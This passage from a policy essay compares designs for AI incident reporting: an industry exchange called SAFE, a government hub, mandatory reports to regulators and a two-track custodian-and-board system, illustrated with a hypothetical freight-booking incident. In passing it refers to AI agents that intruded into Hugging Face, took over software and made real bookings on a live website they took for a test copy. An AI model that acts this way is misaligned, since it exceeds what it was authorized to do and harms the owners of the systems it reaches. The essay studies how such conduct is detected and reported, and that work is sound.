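On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, a group of technology companies published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the drafters belonged to the industry group Open Secure AI Alliance and included people from Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. The foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, is hosting the discussion of the plan.

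According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system gets into someone else's computers without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and believing a target was simulated does not excuse a failure to report. The freight bookings would therefore probably be reportable, even if the agent mistook the real website for the practice copy.

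The draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Who hears from the member |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Customers whose data the incident may have exposed |
| Four business days | SAFE, in a confidential report |
| 30 days | The public, in a preliminary factual report where appropriate |
| 90 days | An update on repairs is due |

Cybersecurity Dive, which reported the 72-hour deadline, noted that the public report would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A reluctant company could interpret that phrase very broadly. Even so, the timetable would have changed how the Medicare breach in Australia was disclosed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, so it would have had to report it to SAFE by August 18 and to the public by about September 11. Australians learned of it from their prime minister on September 24.

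Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE's designers had modeled it on NASA's reporting system. He also compared the harness, the software through which an agent acts, to a flight recorder. This mixes up two institutions, since NASA collects pilots' accounts and the NTSB examines flight recorders. SAFE would do some of both jobs, but the companies that have the incidents would help run it. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

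SAFE also has no safe harbor. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and warns that plaintiffs could demand the logs that members preserve. Injured parties need that factual record, so exposing the logs is less of a flaw than it sounds. The confidential report to SAFE is a larger problem. Without a privilege for the part that explains what went wrong, a member's lawyers would probably cut the report down to what the logs already show.

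Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. Even with more than 120 supporters, the exchange would miss many of the most important incidents if the leading developers stayed out.

Those developers already share some information through an agreement at the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as limited to national security and public safety. It covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. SAFE would at least set some deadlines that outsiders could check.

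### A confidential government hub

A developer that discovers a dangerous new ability in its model could disclose it publicly, report it to the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) described these options and asked Congress to make confidential reporting easier by creating a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub. The hub would collect information about failures, accidents, security breaches and other hazards. They also wanted whistleblowers to have a place to report their concerns.

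The choice of agency can affect how much gets reported. Wei and Heim point out that companies and their staff may trust an agency more if it can't punish them. A regulator may also have a reason not to ask for reports, since a long list of failures can make its supervision look poor. Bills introduced in Congress in 2024 would have set up or explored a voluntary system at NIST, which writes technical standards but does not enforce them.

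A hub could also spare people from working out which agency to call. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Wei and Heim cite a government count of at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, from 22 federal agencies.

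Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) observes that many researchers outside the companies who find a flaw keep it to themselves, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. It recommends a central organization to pass such reports to everyone concerned. A government hub could also do this.

The best evidence against a voluntary hub comes from railroads. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for them, modeled on its aviation system, yet only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a trusted custodian was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much more willing, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no labor unions, which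 help run several of aviation's reporting programs. Persuading a handful of frontier developers should be easier than persuading 800 railroads, but one refusal would leave a much larger gap in the reports.

### Reports to a regulator

Mandatory reporting avoids the problem of organizations joining a scheme but not submitting reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90 percent of the US Food and Drug Administration's main database of drug and device problems. But these reports are mostly about harm that has already happened, and manufacturers know that the agency can punish them.

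California, New York and the EU have chosen this design, but their definitions either excluded the Hugging Face attack or left its coverage unclear. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued that the attack showed a need for better information-sharing requirements. An earlier paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), proposes that the law treat frontier AI development as "security-critical", like nuclear power and aviation, and require companies to report incidents that threaten national security. The proposed regime is for deployed models, so it might have missed all of the best-documented incidents of 2026, which happened during training or testing.

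The industry would prefer to keep some exchanges with government outside any mandate. The Frontier Model Forum describes voluntary briefings to government as informal and "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". Such briefings may be frank, but they also let a company decide that an incident isn't useful to share. Lawmakers could require a short report of serious incidents and keep the informal briefings voluntary.

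### What CSET and GovAI would add

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that none of these channels would be adequate alone. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and looked at healthcare, transportation and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In cybersecurity, the US government had moved from voluntary standards toward mandates.

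CSET proposes three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy way to report what they saw. A central authority would set minimum requirements and a common classification, which agencies could adapt to their own fields. CSET also wants research into collecting technical data automatically, and an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents. It takes the idea for the agency from transportation, where investigators' findings have shaped safety measures.

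GovAI published seven recommendations on September 18, 2026. It argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them.

| Recommendation | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI's June 27 alert reached nobody outside the company until the attack had happened |
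| Cover training, testing and internal use | The EU's definition of a serious incident does not mention tests inside a company |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI set the questions and time limits for METR and Redwood Research |
| Make agents easier to trace to their operators | Hugging Face announced an attack four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were probably responsible |
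| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI erased agents' messages when it replaced a compromised system |
| Pilot a safe harbor for early, candid reports | A report sent to California can reach the official who sues developers |
| Require repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | OpenAI resumed its tests two days after shutting down software that agents had taken over, and the attack began the next day |

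The recommendations on investigation and data seem the most valuable because each makes the others easier to enforce. An investigator can't learn much from erased messages, and a developer is less likely to hide a failure if its logs will be preserved.

Mandatory reporting of near misses is riskier. Wei and Heim cite a medical estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the ratio were similar for AI, a regulator that received ten reports of harm a year could also receive 3,000 reports of near misses, most of them too minor to investigate. By contrast, in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most useful reports, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Sending most near misses to a confidential custodian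 and only the gravest to a regulator would address both points.

Neither CSET nor GovAI centers its plan on separating confidential statements from public investigation, though experience in aviation and the US military suggests they should. A two-track system would separate the two by creating two bodies in law. A custodian would receive staff's accounts and pass on the lessons, while a board would obtain logs, question people and publish its findings.

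### How the designs compare

| Question | Industry exchange (SAFE) | Government hub | Regulator | Two tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would an insider report? | Only if her employer did | Probably, with legal protection | Little beyond the minimum | Probably, to the custodian |
| Could an outsider check? | Only what members publish | Very little | The regulator could, but not the public | Yes, if the board investigates |
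| Do injured parties get the facts? | Yes, if members keep their promises | Not necessarily | Only if the law requires it | Yes, first from the company |
| Do other developers learn? | Members do, and perhaps others | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Would it survive political change? | Probably, while members support it | Only with a firm basis in law | Fairly well | Only with a firm basis in law |

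The engineer's employer could join SAFE without giving her any way to contact it. A hub would serve her better, but she would also need a legal privilege that keeps her report out of lawsuits. In one survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if they had this protection. Survey answers do not always predict behavior, but the figure suggests that a privilege matters to the people who would use it.

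SAFE's draft would require members to notify affected organizations, which California and New York do not. SAFE could also be the quickest to help other developers, because it plans to publish tests and detection rules that they could use directly. Its weakness is that outsiders would have to accept the members' account of what happened.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, proposes keeping reports confidential and making lessons public by default. Exceptions would be narrow and would expire, and someone other than the company could review them. Any of the four designs could usefully adopt this rule, but only the two-track system would also produce a public account detailed enough for an outsider to dispute.

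### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried something close to an independent board for computer failures, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members came from government and industry, and it could not compel anyone to testify.

The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, a hacking group called Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The Microsoft report, published in April 2024, called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate. It also criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the breach on its website for months after admitting the error to the board. Microsoft corrected the page only after repeated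 questions. The board had industry members and no subpoena power, but it still embarrassed one of the world's largest companies and improved the public record.

In January 2025, as Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the review board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Because the dismissals covered every committee, they are weak evidence that anyone wanted to suppress that investigation. But outsiders could not rule that out, and they never got the board's report.

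The department had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power. Congress had not done so, which left the next administration free to empty the board without a vote. The NTSB is in a stronger position because Congress made it fully independent in 1975 and its members serve five-year terms. Trump's removal of one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 qualifies Wei and Heim's description of the agency as insulated from politics, but the agency continued without him and finished its report on the Washington collision.

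Legislation can't guarantee that an investigative body will survive, as England's plan to absorb its health investigators shows, but it does force a government to explain itself to legislators before closing the body. It should also specify what happens to the files after a closure, because an engineer who trusts today's custodian can't know who will run the agency that inherits her statement. NASA's simple solution is to return the reporter's name and destroy the original report, so that a successor would have little to misuse.

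### The freight bookings under two tracks

Suppose Congress had created both bodies before the engineer stopped her test. The law would require companies to warn affected parties immediately, notify the board within 72 hours, and preserve their logs. A safety privilege would cover her statement to the custodian, and a use restriction would prevent her employer from punishing her for her testimony to the board and prevent anyone from using it against her in court.

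| Day | What happens | Who learns what | Protected or published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, day 0 | She stops the test. The company copies the logs and the model to secure storage and telephones the shipping firm | The firm learns the time and number of each booking and can cancel them | Nothing is public yet |
| Monday, day 3 | The company notifies the board. She sends her long report to the custodian | The board learns about the bookings. The custodian learns about the dismissed alert and the postponed work | The notice is factual. Her report is privileged |
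| Wednesday, day 5 | An analyst telephones her, then returns the strip with her name | The custodian learns that dozens of earlier alerts were false | The custodian keeps no copy of her name |
| Day 10 | The custodian warns all developers that teams may stop reading a noisy alert | Other companies can check their own alerts | Published without names or any mention of freight |
| Day 14 | The board examines the logs and interviews the staff | The board learns how the agent reached the real website | Testimony has a use restriction |
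| Day 30 | The board issues preliminary findings | The public learns what the agent did and when the firm heard | Published without an opinion on cause |
| Day 90 | The company reports on its repairs and the board checks them | The public learns which repairs are finished | Published, except for open security holes |
| About a year | The board issues its final report | The public learns what the board thinks went wrong | Published, but inadmissible as evidence of cause |

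The plan could fail on the first day if her manager decides that the bookings don't qualify and sends no notice. The custodian would then know about an incident that the board did not. If the custodian stayed silent, it would help the company conceal the bookings, but if it told the board, the manager might guess who had reported. A reasonable rule would be that once the company has missed its deadline, the custodian may tell the board that a reportable incident occurred, without forwarding her statement. The custodian would have to explain this to staff before they reported anything.

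On day 10, the danger is that readers will recognize the developer. Removing any mention of the freight company may not prevent this if only one developer has recently had trouble with ignored alerts. The custodian could wait until several companies had sent similar reports, but another developer with the same problem might have an incident in the meantime.

A harder problem arises on day 14, when the engineer may tell the board less than she told the custodian, as Air Force witnesses apparently did with their second board. The board might then blame the open connection to the website and never hear about the alerts. The custodian would know that the board's report, though accurate, was incomplete. It would help if the law required companies to log each alert and how staff responded. The dismissal of the alerts would then be part of the factual record, and only the engineer's explanation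 for it would need protection.

The cargo's owner can still sue, and he can use the logs and the board's factual findings and question the engineer under oath. If he wins, the company would normally pay the damages, which gives it a reason to resent the engineer's report. The law would therefore have to protect her job as well as what she said in the report.

### Capture by the industry

Companies could gain control of any of these bodies, most easily SAFE. The bodies that define an incident also influence which failures the public counts. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) makes this argument about the nine categories of evidence that SAFE would preserve. The people who choose those categories do have real influence. But the paper overstates it by suggesting that institutions cannot see an event without such evidence, since Hugging Face and the Nightingale collective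 found incidents from their own traces.

Investigators also need companies' knowledge. Like the NTSB, an AI board could use company experts without letting them decide the cause of an incident. Wei and Heim warn that the close relationship between the FAA and airlines, which helped voluntary reporting succeed, could raise fears of regulatory capture in AI. Separate funding and a ban on outside jobs, like the one for NASA's analysts, would reduce the risk of capture. Companies could still write the repair guidance, since they know the most about repairs and have less to hide there.

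### Secrecy on security grounds

Governments may classify the material that people most want to see. In August 2026 the White House announced a voluntary process for reviewing dangerous AI systems, but *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* notes that the process itself is classified (Coleman, 2026). A hub inside a security agency could become just as opaque, and developers might welcome that.

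Some secrecy is necessary, but sensitive subjects do not always rule out useful reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, published a long and critical account of an espionage operation against American officials. A board could withhold specific passages and set a date for reconsidering each one. A judge or a reviewer with security clearance could settle disputes.

### Too few investigators

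A good investigator would need to understand AI agents, computer security and how organizations fail. AI companies can usually pay people with these skills more than a government can. Wei and Heim note that researchers have not yet agreed on methods for investigating AI incidents. METR and Redwood Research had only three named investigators for the Hugging Face attack and relied heavily on AI to read the evidence.

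This is a strong objection to investigating every incident, but a board could fully investigate perhaps five a year and leave routine ones to the companies, with random checks. Nuclear power uses a similar layered approach, in which national systems pass on to the international one only the events that other countries can learn from. IAPS also recommends giving government the resources to build its own technical capacity. If legislators require reports without paying for people to read them, the reports may go unused, as the FAA's warnings about Route 4 did.

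### Open models and small deployers

Most of the rules so far concern frontier developers, but a small company can download the weights of an open model and run an agent on its own computers. The original developer may never learn what that agent did, and it can't supply the logs because the small company has them. SAFE has an advantage here because its draft covers both open and proprietary systems and invites cloud providers, tool makers and companies that deploy models to join.

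It would be unreasonable to demand a 37-page technical report from a shop with six employees. A lighter duty might require it to warn the people affected, keep the logs for a year, and fill in a short form. In a survey for the European Commission, 81 percent of consumers who reported trouble with a product went to the retailer or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer, and only 10 percent to a government agency. This suggests that the form should go to the company that sold the agent. Such companies could accept reports from their customers and forward the serious ones, and CSET's public channel could catch some of those they ignored.

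Larger developers have their own reason to want this. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. But the aviation statistics he admires are rates, such as accidents per mile flown. Officials can count miles from flight records, but nobody counts the hours that copies of an open model spend working as agents. Without an estimate of that use, a rise in reports from small deployers could mean that their agents had become less safe or that more agents were in use.
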